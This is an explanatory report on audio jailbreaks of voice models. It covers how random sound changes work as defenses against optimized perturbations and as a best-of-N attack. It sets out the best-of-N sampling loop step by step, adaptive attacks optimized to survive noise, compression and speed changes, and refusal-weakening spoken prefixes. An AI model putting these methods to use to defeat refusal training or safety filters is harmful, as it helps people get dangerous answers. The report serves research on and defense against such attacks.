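# Random audio changes as a defense for voice models and as a best-of-N jailbreak

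## How does a voice model process a spoken request, and what can be changed in the sound?

An audio-language model, or voice model, is a language model that takes sound as input. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and an input that gets a model to help anyway is called a jailbreak. Some researchers randomly change incoming audio, for example by adding noise, to destroy hostile signals before the model receives them. Others, beginning with Hughes, Price and colleagues in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), apply similar random changes to a harmful spoken request and send altered copies until one gets an answer that the original recording did not. Following a recording through the model helps explain how changes proposed as a defense can also work as an attack.

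### From waveform to language model

A digital recording stores sound as a waveform, a list of numbers called samples that each give the air pressure at one instant. Voice models commonly work with 16,000 samples per second, so a six-second request is a list of 96,000 samples. Six seconds is about the average length of the harmful requests that Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) synthesized for *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*.

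The report *Voxtral* (2025), on two open-weight voice models from the French company Mistral, illustrates the steps. Software first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Each cell holds the logarithm of the energy in one frequency band at one moment. The bands follow the mel scale, which is finer at low frequencies, roughly as human hearing is. Voxtral uses 128 bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds, so six seconds of speech become 600 columns. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar conversion that computes each column from a 25-millisecond window, so neighboring windows overlap.

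The spectrogram then enters the audio encoder, a neural network that Voxtral takes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. The encoder halves the time resolution and puts out 50 vectors (lists of numbers) per second, so 300 for the six-second request. Each vector draws on the surrounding sound as well as its own instant, which means that a change in one part of a recording can alter the vectors for another part. Next comes the adapter, a small network that merges every four vectors into one and gives the result the size that the language model expects. That leaves 75 vectors, each covering 80 milliseconds. (Voxtral actually pads short recordings to 30 seconds, so the language model receives 375, most of them for silence.)

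The language model takes these vectors in place of vectors for written words and generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The system does not need to write out a transcript. If one recording of a sentence is slightly faster than another but otherwise identical, the language model receives different vectors for the two, and it treats them alike only to the extent that it learned to do so in training.

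The survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) describes this chain of encoder, adapter and language model as the typical design. The language model usually starts as a text model, and developers often freeze it or retrain it only lightly when they add sound. One exception to the typical design is the system in *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026), which has no audio encoder and feeds spectrogram features almost directly to the language model. Another is the system in *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), which puts audio codes and text tokens into a single stream.

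Much less is public about closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's service. Hughes and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture behind GPT-4o's voice mode, and they could not tell whether it followed the chain above. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which announces the later model GPT-Realtime-2, covers abilities, prices and safeguards but not how sound reaches the language model. Some closed models are better documented. Alibaba offers Qwen3.5-Omni through an API, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes its front end in detail. Still, most explanations of why an attack works on a closed voice model are extrapolated from open ones. A closed service may also include more than the model. For example, OpenAI runs classifiers over live voice sessions and can halt a conversation that they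 flag.

These products also change quickly. Hughes and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 in 2024. On 19 November 2026, OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-Live-1.1, which can listen and speak at the same time, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026).

### Six ordinary changes

An augmentation is an ordinary change to a recording that leaves the words recognizable. Hughes and colleagues used six: speed, pitch, volume, background noise, background music and background speech.

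Speed is set as a multiplier, so at 1.25 a six-second request lasts 4.8 seconds and its spectrogram is compressed in time. The words keep their order and most of their shape until the syllables get too short. Hughes and colleagues found that harmful requests failed almost completely above three times normal speed, probably because the speech had become hard to understand.

Musicians measure pitch in cents, with 100 to a semitone and 1,200 to an octave, which is a doubling of frequency. A shift of c cents multiplies every frequency by 2^(c/1200), so raising a voice by 500 cents moves a 120-hertz tone to about 160 hertz. On the spectrogram, the shift moves energy to higher or lower bands without changing the timing, so a listener hears the same sentence from what sounds like a different speaker.

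Changing the volume multiplies every sample by the same number, called the gain. A gain of 2 adds about 6 decibels. Because the spectrogram stores logarithms, a gain adds the same constant to nearly every cell and leaves the pattern of the speech intact. Volume is the only one of the six changes that a single division can undo, within limits. Samples in a 16-bit file must be whole numbers between −32,768 and 32,767, so a very large gain flattens the peaks and a very small one rounds quiet sounds to zero.

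The three background changes all add a second recording to the first, sample by sample. Their strength is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the request with the power of the background:

signal-to-noise ratio in decibels = 10 × log10(power of request ÷ power of background)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, the request and the added sound are equally strong. At 10 the request has ten times the power, and at −10 it has a tenth. (One appendix of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reverses the scale, with the noise dominating at 30 decibels, but another uses the standard direction, as this report does.) Noise such as running water fills the gaps between words and covers the quieter consonants. Music does much the same with sustained tones and a beat. Background speech is harder for the model because it adds other words in the same frequency range, and the model has to work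 out which voice is making the request.

To make an altered copy, Hughes and colleagues draw a separate random number x for each change from a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, then convert x into physical units. The last column below shows the range that covers about two-thirds of draws, calculated from their formulas.

| Change | Conversion | Range for x from −1 to 1 | Range for x from −0.25 to 0.25 |
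|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (multiplier) | 2^(1.5x) | 0.35 to 2.8 | 0.77 to 1.3 |
| Pitch (cents) | 2000x | −2,000 to 2,000 | −500 to 500 |
| Volume (gain) | 10^(3x) | 0.001 to 1,000 | 0.18 to 5.6 |
| Noise, music, speech (signal-to-noise ratio, decibels) | 20x + 10 | −10 to 30 | 5 to 15 |

The extremes lie four standard deviations from the mean, so a given change should go beyond them only about once in 16,000 draws. In the background row, even x = 0 gives a ratio of 10 decibels, so every copy contains noise, music and a second voice at some level. The changes are applied in a fixed order (speed, pitch, background speech, noise, volume, music), since shifting the pitch after adding music, for instance, would shift the music too.

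Feng and colleagues tested whether words remain recognizable after a milder set of changes, with speeds from 0.80 to 1.25, pitch shifts of up to about three semitones and gains from −12 to +6 decibels, along with noise, echo and compression. They transcribed 160 altered recordings with Whisper and compared the transcripts with the original text. On average, Whisper got 1.9% of the words wrong, and the error was 10% or less in 95% of the recordings. Hughes and colleagues allowed wider ranges and judged the limits by ear, one change at a time, so some of their copies with six changes are presumably much harder to follow.

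### Two kinds of attack

Whether a change of this sort helps or harms depends on what makes the recording hostile. There are two cases, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

An optimized perturbation is a small waveform change that an attacker computes against a model to force a chosen behavior, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to help. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate whether raising or lowering each of the 96,000 samples makes that reply more likely, adjust them all slightly, and repeat many times. The result may sound like faint hiss over an innocent sentence. Its effect depends on the exact waveform, because thousands of tiny changes work together on one particular encoder and language model.

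A plain spoken request is a harmful request said aloud, by a person or a speech synthesizer, with no computed signal hidden in the sound. Its harm lies in the words, so a transcript would be just as harmful. Transcribing a recording that carries an optimized perturbation, however, usually removes the perturbation.

Augmentations, by definition, change the waveform but not the words, so they are a natural defense to try against optimized perturbations. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) includes tests of MP3 compression for this purpose, and *SPIRIT* (2025) includes random noise as a baseline defense. A plain spoken request has no perturbation to remove, so an augmentation may slightly change the voice or pace but leaves the request itself intact.

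The two kinds can overlap. *I am bad* (2025) showed that optimizing a sound without a limit on loudness tends to produce something like first-person speech in sinister language, so part of the sound's effect can come from something resembling words. Degrading the audio did not reliably weaken the attacks. A recording can also combine both kinds: a harmful request spoken aloud and an added perturbation that suppresses the refusal. Removing the perturbation then leaves a plain spoken request, and the attack fails only if the model refuses it.

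### Refusal training, temperature and attack success rate

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down such requests. Developers show the model harmful requests with refusals as the correct reply, or score refusals above compliance, and adjust its weights until refusal becomes the more likely response. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) begins its account of safety work on the company's 2026 voice models with training of this general kind. The training shifts probabilities, most dependably for inputs that resemble the training examples, and does not add a separate rule that checks each request.

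For voice models, many of those examples may be text. Voxtral's preference training shows how this can happen, though it aimed at better answers in general rather than refusals in particular. The model produced two candidate replies for each example. The developers then replaced the audio with its transcript before a scoring model ranked the replies, so the ranking could not reflect how the request sounded. Developers have to test whether refusals learned this way hold up for a fast, high-pitched voice over music. OpenAI had early hints of a problem. The GPT-4o system card, as reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, mentions anecdotal drops in safety robustness with low-quality audio, background noise and echoes.

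Chance enters when the model writes its reply. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. Suppose only two openings are possible, and the one leading to a refusal scores 3 points higher. At temperature 1 the odds of a refusal are about 20 to 1, so roughly one reply in 21 starts to comply. At temperature 0.5 the odds are about 400 to 1. At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the model refuses every time.

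Hughes and colleagues ran their main audio experiments at temperature 1, where an attacker can get lucky by simply resending the same file. Feng and colleagues always took the top-scoring token, which amounts to temperature 0, so in their results a different outcome should come from a different sound. (Hughes and colleagues found that commercial services vary a little even at temperature 0, because of rounding and the way the computation is spread over machines.)

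The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers within a stated number of attempts. Studies differ on what counts as an answer. Hughes and colleagues accepted any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, while the automated judge that Feng and colleagues used required specific, usable content. Every extra attempt gives an automated judge another chance to mislabel a harmless reply as a success, so Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent jailbreak by hand.

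The number of attempts can affect the attack success rate as much as the choice of model. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models, including the two Voxtral models and Qwen3-Omni, on the same 100 harmful requests. The average success rate was 7.1% with one unaltered recording per request. It rose to 22.3% when they allowed up to 20 versions of each recording, the original plus 19 with random signal changes. If two laboratories each published one of these figures for their own model without stating the number of attempts, readers would wrongly conclude that one model was three times as easy to jailbreak as the other.

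## Why would random changes to the sound remove an attack?

Because an optimized perturbation depends on the exact waveform, changing the recording can break it. Let x be the original recording and d the perturbation, so the attacker sends x + d. A defender can draw a random change T, such as a slightly different speed or some added noise, and give the model only the changed version:

reply = model(T(x + d))

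Researchers call this purification, which means changing an input to destroy any attack hidden in it before the model receives it. They hope T will break d but leave the words in x intact.

### Why a fitted pattern can break

A rough calculation shows how much an attack depends on fitting its changes to the individual samples. Suppose that changing sample i by a small amount d_i raises the model's score for a harmful reply by g_i × d_i, and that these effects add up. The attacker gives each d_i the same sign as g_i, so every change raises the score. With random noise of the same size, some changes raise the score and others lower it, so most of the effect cancels out. If all n samples matter equally, the fitted pattern has √n times the typical effect of the noise, or about 310 times for a six-second recording of 96,000 samples.

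Real models are not this simple, but experiments show a clear gap between optimized and random changes. In *GRM*, Wang, Na and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open-weight voice model from Alibaba. The model answered 19.2% of their spoken harmful requests with no perturbation, 21.2% with random noise, and 92.3% with an optimized perturbation under the same size limit.

The weights g_i are specific to one recording and one model. Speeding the recording up by 5% moves the sound at three seconds to 2.86 seconds. Voxtral's language model receives one vector for every 80 milliseconds of audio, so the sound moves by nearly two vectors. Raising the pitch by a semitone moves energy at 4,000 hertz to about 4,240 hertz, two or three bands up on a 128-band spectrogram. The model can still follow the speech because its training included many voices and speaking rates, but the attacker fitted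 d to the original times and frequencies. Volume looks like the least promising of the six changes because a gain multiplies x and d by the same factor, so d keeps its share of the sound.

It is harder to explain why adding noise would remove an attack. Noise leaves d in place and adds random values to it, and in the simple sum above, noise as strong as d would have only about 1/310 of d's effect. It might still work for at least two reasons. The spectrogram is logarithmic, so in the quiet gaps between words, faint noise can change a cell as much as a faint perturbation does. The attack may also have only barely made the model comply, in which case any small disturbance can stop it from complying.

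Experimental evidence suggests that an attack depends on how well the perturbation fits the recording. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues at Amazon (2024) took perturbations that had worked on one recording and trimmed or repeated them to match the length of another. Even with ten borrowed perturbations per recording, only 5% to 8% of requests succeeded, compared with more than 90% when the perturbation was made for the recording itself.

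Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, cut pieces out of perturbations instead. Their attack on Qwen2-Audio succeeded on 76.7% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 0.8% without the perturbation. When they divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands of equal energy and removed any one band, success fell to between 7% and 16%. In a smaller test on 50 requests, with the eight bands divided differently, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with all eight bands and 28% with seven. A defender could not copy this procedure, because Chen and colleagues edited d by itself and a defender receives only the sum x + d. But the results suggest that an attack can fail even when most of its perturbation remains.

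Optimized text attacks can be fragile in the same way. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the replies. Changing a small percentage of the characters in an optimized suffix often cut its success rate by more than a factor of ten.

### What has to be true for T to help

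The model must still understand T(x), because the defense also changes harmless users' recordings. The defense therefore works only if some strength of T breaks the perturbation d but leaves the speech understandable.

The model must then refuse T(x), the harmful request that remains once d is gone. Chen and colleagues also tested LLaMA-Omni, which answered 41% of harmful requests with no perturbation and 61% with one. Even a perfect purifier could only have brought the success rate back down to 41%. (That figure depends heavily on the questions and the judge: *SPIRIT* recorded no successes at all when it put unperturbed harmful requests to the same model.)

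Finally, the attacker must not have designed d to survive T. Most tests of purification don't check this condition, because they use perturbations made against an undefended model and add the defense afterwards.

### Random noise

Noise is the random change with the most evidence behind it. Peri and colleagues tested it on four voice models they had built. In three of them, the link between the encoder and the language model was pretrained on speech recognition. The test set had 180 harmful questions read aloud by 15 American English speakers, with each recording at two sampling rates. For each recording a model had originally refused, they optimized a perturbation for up to 100 rounds to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. The perturbations were very faint, averaging 62 to 68 decibels below the speech.

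The defense, called time-domain noise flooding, adds white noise (random values with equal power at all frequencies) to the waveform. Without it, the attacks succeeded 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. With noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 decibels, they succeeded 3% to 8% of the time, and at 24 decibels, 0% to 2.5% of the time.

The result at 60 decibels is striking because the noise has only a millionth of the power of the speech and is just slightly stronger than the perturbations. Such weak noise may work partly because Peri and colleagues stopped optimizing each perturbation as soon as the model gave an unsafe and relevant reply, so many of the perturbations were probably only just strong enough to succeed.

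Wang and colleagues got a very different result with a single perturbation that they trained for longer and on 416 spoken requests. They added it directly to the spectrogram and tested it on 104 other requests. Random noise, which they describe as a lightweight disturbance, lowered its success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 92.3% to 91.4%, a difference of one request. Local smoothing, which evens out neighboring values, lowered it to 56.7%. Noise may have done so little because a perturbation that has to work on hundreds of different recordings cannot depend on the details of any one of them.

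Noise also has a cost for ordinary users. Peri and colleagues put 100 harmless spoken questions to three of their models and counted the helpful answers:

| Language model inside the voice model | No noise | Noise at 60 decibels | Noise at 30 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| Mistral | 79 | 70 | 71 |
| Mistral with extra safety training | 81 | 73 | 69 |

Losing 7 to 12 answers out of 100 seems like a lot for a defense that would run on every request, though Peri and colleagues consider the impact on usefulness minimal. Some of the loss may be chance, since there were only 100 questions and the Mistral model did slightly worse with the fainter noise.

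*SPIRIT* measured how Qwen2-Audio's performance dropped under much louder noise, starting at about 2% of the maximum amplitude. At that level, the model's word error rate rose from 2.6% to 7.3% on clear read speech and from 5.3% to 21.3% on harder recordings. Its average score for chat replies fell from 6.77 to 5.96 out of 10. At five times that amplitude, the word error rate reached 27.9% even on the clear recordings. A denoising program, which tries to remove noise, did much less damage, with a word error rate of 3.4% and a chat score of 6.28. It also raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to 99.2%.

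### Speed, pitch, volume and music

There is much less evidence for changes other than noise. The survey by Feng and colleagues lists two studies that purify audio for voice models, and both add Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve). It lists no defense that randomly varies speed, pitch or volume, or that adds music or background speech, and tests of these changes as purifiers are hard to find elsewhere. The argument that they would break a perturbation is therefore mostly extrapolated from noise and a few fixed changes.

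*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest test to a speed or pitch change. The researchers, at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, optimized a four-second noise that made Qwen2-Audio produce the phrase "Hey Qwen", as if someone had spoken a wake word. They tested the digital file and an iPhone recording of it playing through a laptop speaker. Both worked every time on the undefended model.

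Sadasivan and colleagues then tried three changes that they had not used when they made the noise: changing the sample rate, spectral gating, and EnCodec. Spectral gating reduces noise by turning down the parts of the spectrogram that look like steady background. EnCodec is a neural network that compresses audio into a short code and rebuilds the sound from it. Each of the three applies a fixed setting, so none is a random defense.

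| Change before the model | Success, digital file | Success, re-recorded file |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate × 0.4, × 0.6 or × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral gating at 25%, 50% or 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Spectral gating at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

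The attack in the re-recorded file was easier to disrupt, presumably because the speaker, the room and the microphone had already weakened the pattern. EnCodec worked best, probably because it was built to keep what matters to how a recording sounds and discards much of the rest. At 24 kilobits per second it keeps more detail, and half of the attacks with the digital file still succeeded.

If the model reads a resampled file as though it still had 16,000 samples per second, a factor of 0.8 makes the sound 1.25 times as fast and about 386 cents higher. The paper does not specify whether the model read the files this way. If it did, the attacks in the digital file still worked at nearly all the speeds used for most best-of-N copies (0.77 to 1.3), so a defender who picked speeds at random from that range would have stopped few of them, at least with the digital file.

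These percentages are coarse because each comes from ten replies. The target was also a harmless phrase, and making a model repeat a wake word may be easier or harder than making it drop a refusal. Sadasivan and colleagues did not measure how the three changes affect ordinary speech, so the EnCodec result does not show how much EnCodec would degrade it.

The same trade-off appears in voice cloning, except that the defender adds the perturbation and the attacker tries to remove it. *SafeSpeech* (2025) perturbs a person's recordings so that a cloning system cannot learn the voice properly. The protection remained effective in tests that included MP3 compression, a speed change, and rebuilding the sound from its mel spectrogram. These changes disrupted the perturbation, but they could also damage the speech that the cloner wanted to learn from.

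### Attackers who plan for the change

The main objection to purification is that an attacker who knows which changes to expect can include them in the optimization. Instead of finding a perturbation that works on one exact recording, the attacker looks for one that works on average:

choose d to minimize the average, over random draws of T, of loss(model(T(x + d)), target reply)

The loss is a number that gets smaller as the target reply becomes more likely. At each step the attacker draws some random changes, applies them to the current x + d, works out how each audio sample should move to lower the average loss, and adjusts d slightly. Details that help under one draw and hurt under the next tend to cancel out. The remaining details work under most draws, including ones the attacker has never tried.

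Sadasivan and colleagues used this method to make their attack noise work when played through the air. They optimized it through up to three kinds of random change. Time shifts moved the start of the sound to a random point and wrapped the end around to the beginning. Added random noise had an amplitude of up to 2% of the maximum. Masking, which follows a training method called SpecAugment, blanked out up to ten random frequency bands. They played each result through the laptop speaker and recorded it with the phone. Attack noise optimized without these changes never worked. Time shifts did not help, alone or with added random noise. Time shifts and masking together gave 70% success, and all three changes gave 100%.

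So optimizing an attack under random changes helps only if they resemble the changes the sound will actually go through. A defender may therefore be able to choose a T that the attacker has not prepared for, but this protection is weak because it lasts only until the attacker learns what T is. Sadasivan and colleagues make this point about their own defenses. Time shifts defeated noise that they had optimized without shifts, but stopped working once they included shifts in the optimization. They did not run the same test against spectral gating or EnCodec. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), on an attack that overloads speech models, raises the same concern about compression, resampling, filtering and noise.

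Peri and colleagues tested their noise defense against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defense and designs the attack around it. On one of the Flan-T5 models, noise at 24 decibels cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 90.9% to 2.5%, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded 68.2% of the time. That attacker needed a much stronger perturbation, on average 10 decibels below the speech instead of 60, which is 100,000 times the power. Peri and colleagues limited the attack to 100 rounds and note that more rounds could raise its success rate.

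Random noise can be a more effective defense against an informed attacker when the attack's loudness is limited. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) attacked a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time. They kept each perturbation quiet enough for the surrounding sound to hide it from human listeners, and adapted the attack to each defense. Jailbreaks succeeded 76.2% of the time without a defense, 44.6% with a speech-cleaning program in front of the model, and 24.4% with a defense based on random noise. The noise also raised the word error rate from 7.4% to 9.8% and made the model worse at taking turns in conversation.

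Such a limit is realistic when someone plays a hostile sound near another person's phone, because they have good reason to keep it inaudible. A user who wants harmful answers from their own voice assistant has no need to hide the sound, so the unlimited attack in *SpeechGuard* is more realistic in that case.

The same method can also be used against speed changes and compression. *AudioJailbreak* expresses a speed-up as a function that the attacker can optimize through. The resulting sped-up recording jailbreaks the model, but people nearby cannot make out the words. The paper uses one fixed speed at a time, but averaging over several would take little extra work. Compression involves rounding, which normally prevents the attacker from calculating how to change each sample. Shamsaie and Modarressi got around this by ignoring the rounding step during that calculation. The model they attacked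 already turns all incoming sound into codes, much as EnCodec does, and their jailbreaks still succeeded three times out of four. It is therefore doubtful that EnCodec's near-perfect result would hold against an attacker who prepared for it.

Chen and colleagues similarly found that removing one band from a finished perturbation usually ruined it. But when they restricted the perturbation to a random half of the time-frequency cells from the start and optimized it again, success averaged 86%. This was a pilot with only 20 requests, but it suggests that optimized perturbations are fragile largely because of how attackers make them, and that many other perturbations would have the same effect.

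### Requests with nothing to remove

For a plain spoken request, d is zero. If the model would have refused x, T can at best leave that refusal in place.

Random changes do not always remove an attack. Besides their optimized attack, Wang and colleagues tested spoken requests that they had altered at random, with one altered copy per request. Qwen2-Audio answered 48.1% of the copies with best-of-N changes, and 56.7% after noise was added as a defense. For another set of audio edits, the rate rose from 49.0% to 62.5% with the noise. With 104 requests, these are increases of 9 and 14 requests, some of which could be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the noise makes the requests more effective by covering up abrupt artifacts left by the edits.

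The direction of the effect depends on the model. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025), adding machine noise to harmful speech changed the success rate by −6.1 to +28.6 percentage points, while none of the edits had much effect on GPT-4o's audio model. Peri and colleagues took 158 recordings that SpeechGPT, an older public voice model, had answered safely and added random noise to each one three times. At least one of the three replies was harmful for 20.3% of the recordings with noise at 30 decibels and for 22.2% at 60 decibels. They did not report the success rate for three attempts with the unchanged recordings, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the noise rather than the repeated attempts.

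## How often does best-of-N sampling of the same changes succeed?

Three noisy copies of a request were sometimes enough to get a harmful reply from SpeechGPT. Best-of-N jailbreaking uses the same approach with six random changes and thousands of copies. Hughes and colleagues released the method in December 2024 and published it at NeurIPS 2025. They developed it while testing voice models, after simpler attacks had mostly failed.

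### The loop

The attacker starts with one recording of a harmful request and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random number for each of the six changes.
2. Apply the six changes to the original recording.
3. Send the altered copy to the model.
4. Have another language model judge whether the reply is harmful.
5. Stop if it is, or if N attempts have failed. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Every round starts from the original recording, so the attacker learns nothing from a refusal. The attacker also needs no access to the model's internals, so the method works on closed services. Hughes and colleagues used the same three background files (one noise, one piece of music and one voice) and varied only their loudness.

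A purifier could not use the most extreme settings, such as three times normal speed or a pitch shift of 20 semitones, because it would have to apply them to every harmless user's speech too. An attacker can use them because a copy that the model cannot understand wastes only one attempt.

But most copies are much milder than that. Under Hughes and colleagues' formulas, about one copy in eight has its speed, pitch and volume all within the milder ranges that Feng and colleagues used, where speech remained easy to transcribe. The background sounds differ more from what a purifier would use. In a typical best-of-N copy, each of the three backgrounds has 100,000 times the power of the faintest noise that Peri and colleagues used as a defense.

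Hughes and colleagues chose the spread of the random numbers by experiment. With 480 attempts per request on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a standard deviation of 0.25 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. Presumably, smaller changes make the copies too similar and larger ones make too many of them unintelligible. Using all six changes also worked better than using four.

### Results on four models from 2024

The main test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing language models. Hughes and colleagues left out requests about copyrighted text and those that depend on an accompanying document. They had people read the requests aloud and allowed up to 7,200 attempts at each, or up to 1.1 million per model.

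GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers then checked the apparent successes by hand. To reduce false alarms, the software ignored any reply of 50 words or fewer and any reply that mostly repeated the request.

| Model | Requests answered within 7,200 attempts | Approximate number out of 159 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 113 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 71% | 113 |
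| DiVA | 87% | 138 |

GPT-4o Realtime, the service behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, replies in both speech and text, and Hughes and colleagues graded the text. The paper's introduction gives the success rate against this model as 72%. DiVA is an open-weight voice model built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. For the Gemini models, the researchers turned off an optional safety filter because an attacker would do the same.

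A request that a model refused 7,199 times and answered once counts as a success, so these rates are a poor guide to how the model would respond to someone who asks once.

The grading rules could bias the success rates in either direction. Counting incomplete answers as successes makes the rates higher than they would be under a strict standard. But sampling stopped as soon as GPT-4o flagged a reply as a success, so if the researchers later rejected that reply, the request counted as a failure even though another attempt might have worked. Hughes and colleagues noticed that this made the success rate seem to level off in some of their text experiments.

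At least one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more vulnerable through speech than through text. At 7,200 attempts, it answered about 10 percentage points more of the requests when they were spoken than when they were typed with random misspellings and capital letters.

Hughes and colleagues also combined best-of-N with a spoken prefix, a passage placed before the request to weaken the model's refusals. GPT-4o wrote the prefixes and revised them based on how well they worked. After 6,000 attempts, the combination raised the success rate from 59.1% to 87.4% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 70.4% to 94.3% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. It matched the final rates of ordinary best-of-N after only 31 attempts on Pro and 24 on Flash. Much of this gain comes from the words in the prefix. Without any random changes, the best prefix worked on 76.7% of the requests to Flash, but only 34.0% of those to Pro.

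### One change at a time

Single changes were far less effective. Before developing best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues tried each kind of change separately, using requests read by a synthetic American voice. They varied the strength of each change over a wide range and also tried echo, different accents and different tones of voice. Across all the models and settings, the largest gain over the unaltered recording was about 5 percentage points.

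Even that five-point gain is uncertain, because it amounts to about 8 of 159 requests, or 4 of the 74 that the researchers could test on GPT-4o before reaching the service's usage limits. It is also the largest of many small differences, so it is probably partly due to luck.

The results showed a few rough patterns. Slowing the speech helped most with Gemini 1.5 Pro, while speeds between normal and double worked best on Gemini 1.5 Flash and DiVA. Noise and music were most effective when they were quieter than the request. Background speech rarely helped, and pitch and volume had no consistent effect.

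The single changes may have done little because each was applied alone. To test whether some combinations worked better, Hughes and colleagues drew 480 random sets of six values and applied every set to every request. No set got either Gemini model to answer more than 4% of the requests. They then combined the most promising single changes by hand. The best of these combinations worked on 5% of requests to Flash and 8% to Pro.

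So no combination was strong enough for an attacker to reuse. Best-of-N reached success rates of 59% and 71% on the same two models by giving each request thousands of tries with different values.

### Other tests of best-of-N and similar edits

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, repeated the attack on 12 voice models, with the same kinds of edits and up to 600 altered copies of each of 246 requests. The average success rate was 54.2%, compared with 21.5% for unaltered recordings. An attack took 57.7 attempts on average. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DiVA largely resisted a set of 18 preset edits but often failed against best-of-N.

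The average covers 12 models whose refusal training differs widely. GPT-4o answered 3.3% of the unaltered requests and LLaMA-Omni answered 58.9%. The result also depends more on an automated judge than Hughes and colleagues' result does. Peng and colleagues had people check 180 of the judge's decisions, and they agreed closely with the judge, whose false-positive rate was 1.7%. But if a judge wrongly counted just one refusal in 1,000 as a success, about 45% of the requests that a model always refused would appear to succeed within 600 attempts.

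*Jailbreak-AudioBench* allows a closer comparison between single and combined edits. It turned 4,700 harmful questions into synthetic speech, made 20 edited versions of each, and sent each version to a model once. The edits included changes in speed and pitch, background noise, a louder first second, rising intonation, imitations of celebrities, and laughing or screaming voices. The paper counted an attack as successful if the reply was longer than 50 words and Llama Guard 3, an automated safety classifier, labeled it harmful.

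The researchers then took 262 of the most openly harmful questions and made 32 versions of each by combining edits to speed, loudness, background noise, and accent or emotion. They counted an attack as successful if any of the 32 versions worked. This is a small best-of-N attack that uses a fixed set of versions instead of random draws.

| Model | Largest gain from a single edit (percentage points) | Unaltered recording | Any of 32 combinations |
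|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 0.2 | 12.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.1 | 13.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 0.7% | 8.4% |
| BLSP | 4.0 | 48.1% | 87.8% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.6 | 3.4% | 47.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 7.9 | 16.8% | 65.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 21.4 | 31.6% | 85.1% |

The single-edit column covers the openly harmful questions, of which most models received 2,497 and GPT-4o received a smaller set of 262. On Qwen2-Audio, 19 of the 20 single edits lowered the success rate, but trying all 32 combinations more than tripled it. A model can therefore seem robust when researchers test one edit at a time, yet fail against someone who tries a few dozen combinations. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from the edits, because the researchers did not send the unaltered recordings 32 times for comparison.

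The same edit could also have very different effects on closely related models. Rising intonation lowered the success rate by 25 to 28 points on SALMONN-7B but changed it by −1.0 to +11.7 points on the larger SALMONN-13B. A lower rate does not necessarily mean the model recognized the request as harmful, since the model may just have understood less of the request.

To investigate the differences between models, the researchers plotted the vectors that three of the models computed for edited recordings. They used t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane and keeps similar ones close together where possible. In the audio encoders of all three models, recordings with the same edit clustered together, even when they contained different questions.

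The three models differed in their later layers. In Qwen2-Audio, the points were grouping by meaning by layer 8 of the language model, and by layer 31 the edited recordings had mostly merged with the originals. In SALMONN-7B, the points still formed separate clusters at layer 31, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 was in between. These differences match how strongly single edits affected each model, which suggests that an edit has less effect when the language model has learned to filter it out.

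Three models are too few to establish that explanation, and t-SNE plots can exaggerate or hide the distances between groups. In any case, merging the edited recordings with the originals did not protect Qwen2-Audio from the 32 combinations.

### Searching for edits that avoid a refusal

Best-of-N chooses its changes at random, while AJailBench, a benchmark that Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Audio Jailbreak*, includes a more directed search. They began with 1,495 spoken prompts based on text jailbreaks that had worked on ChatGPT, so the wording was already adversarial before they edited the sound. Their seven edits changed the volume, pitch or speed, cut out up to a tenth of a second, faded the recording in and out, or added an inaudible tone or a background sound such as rain.

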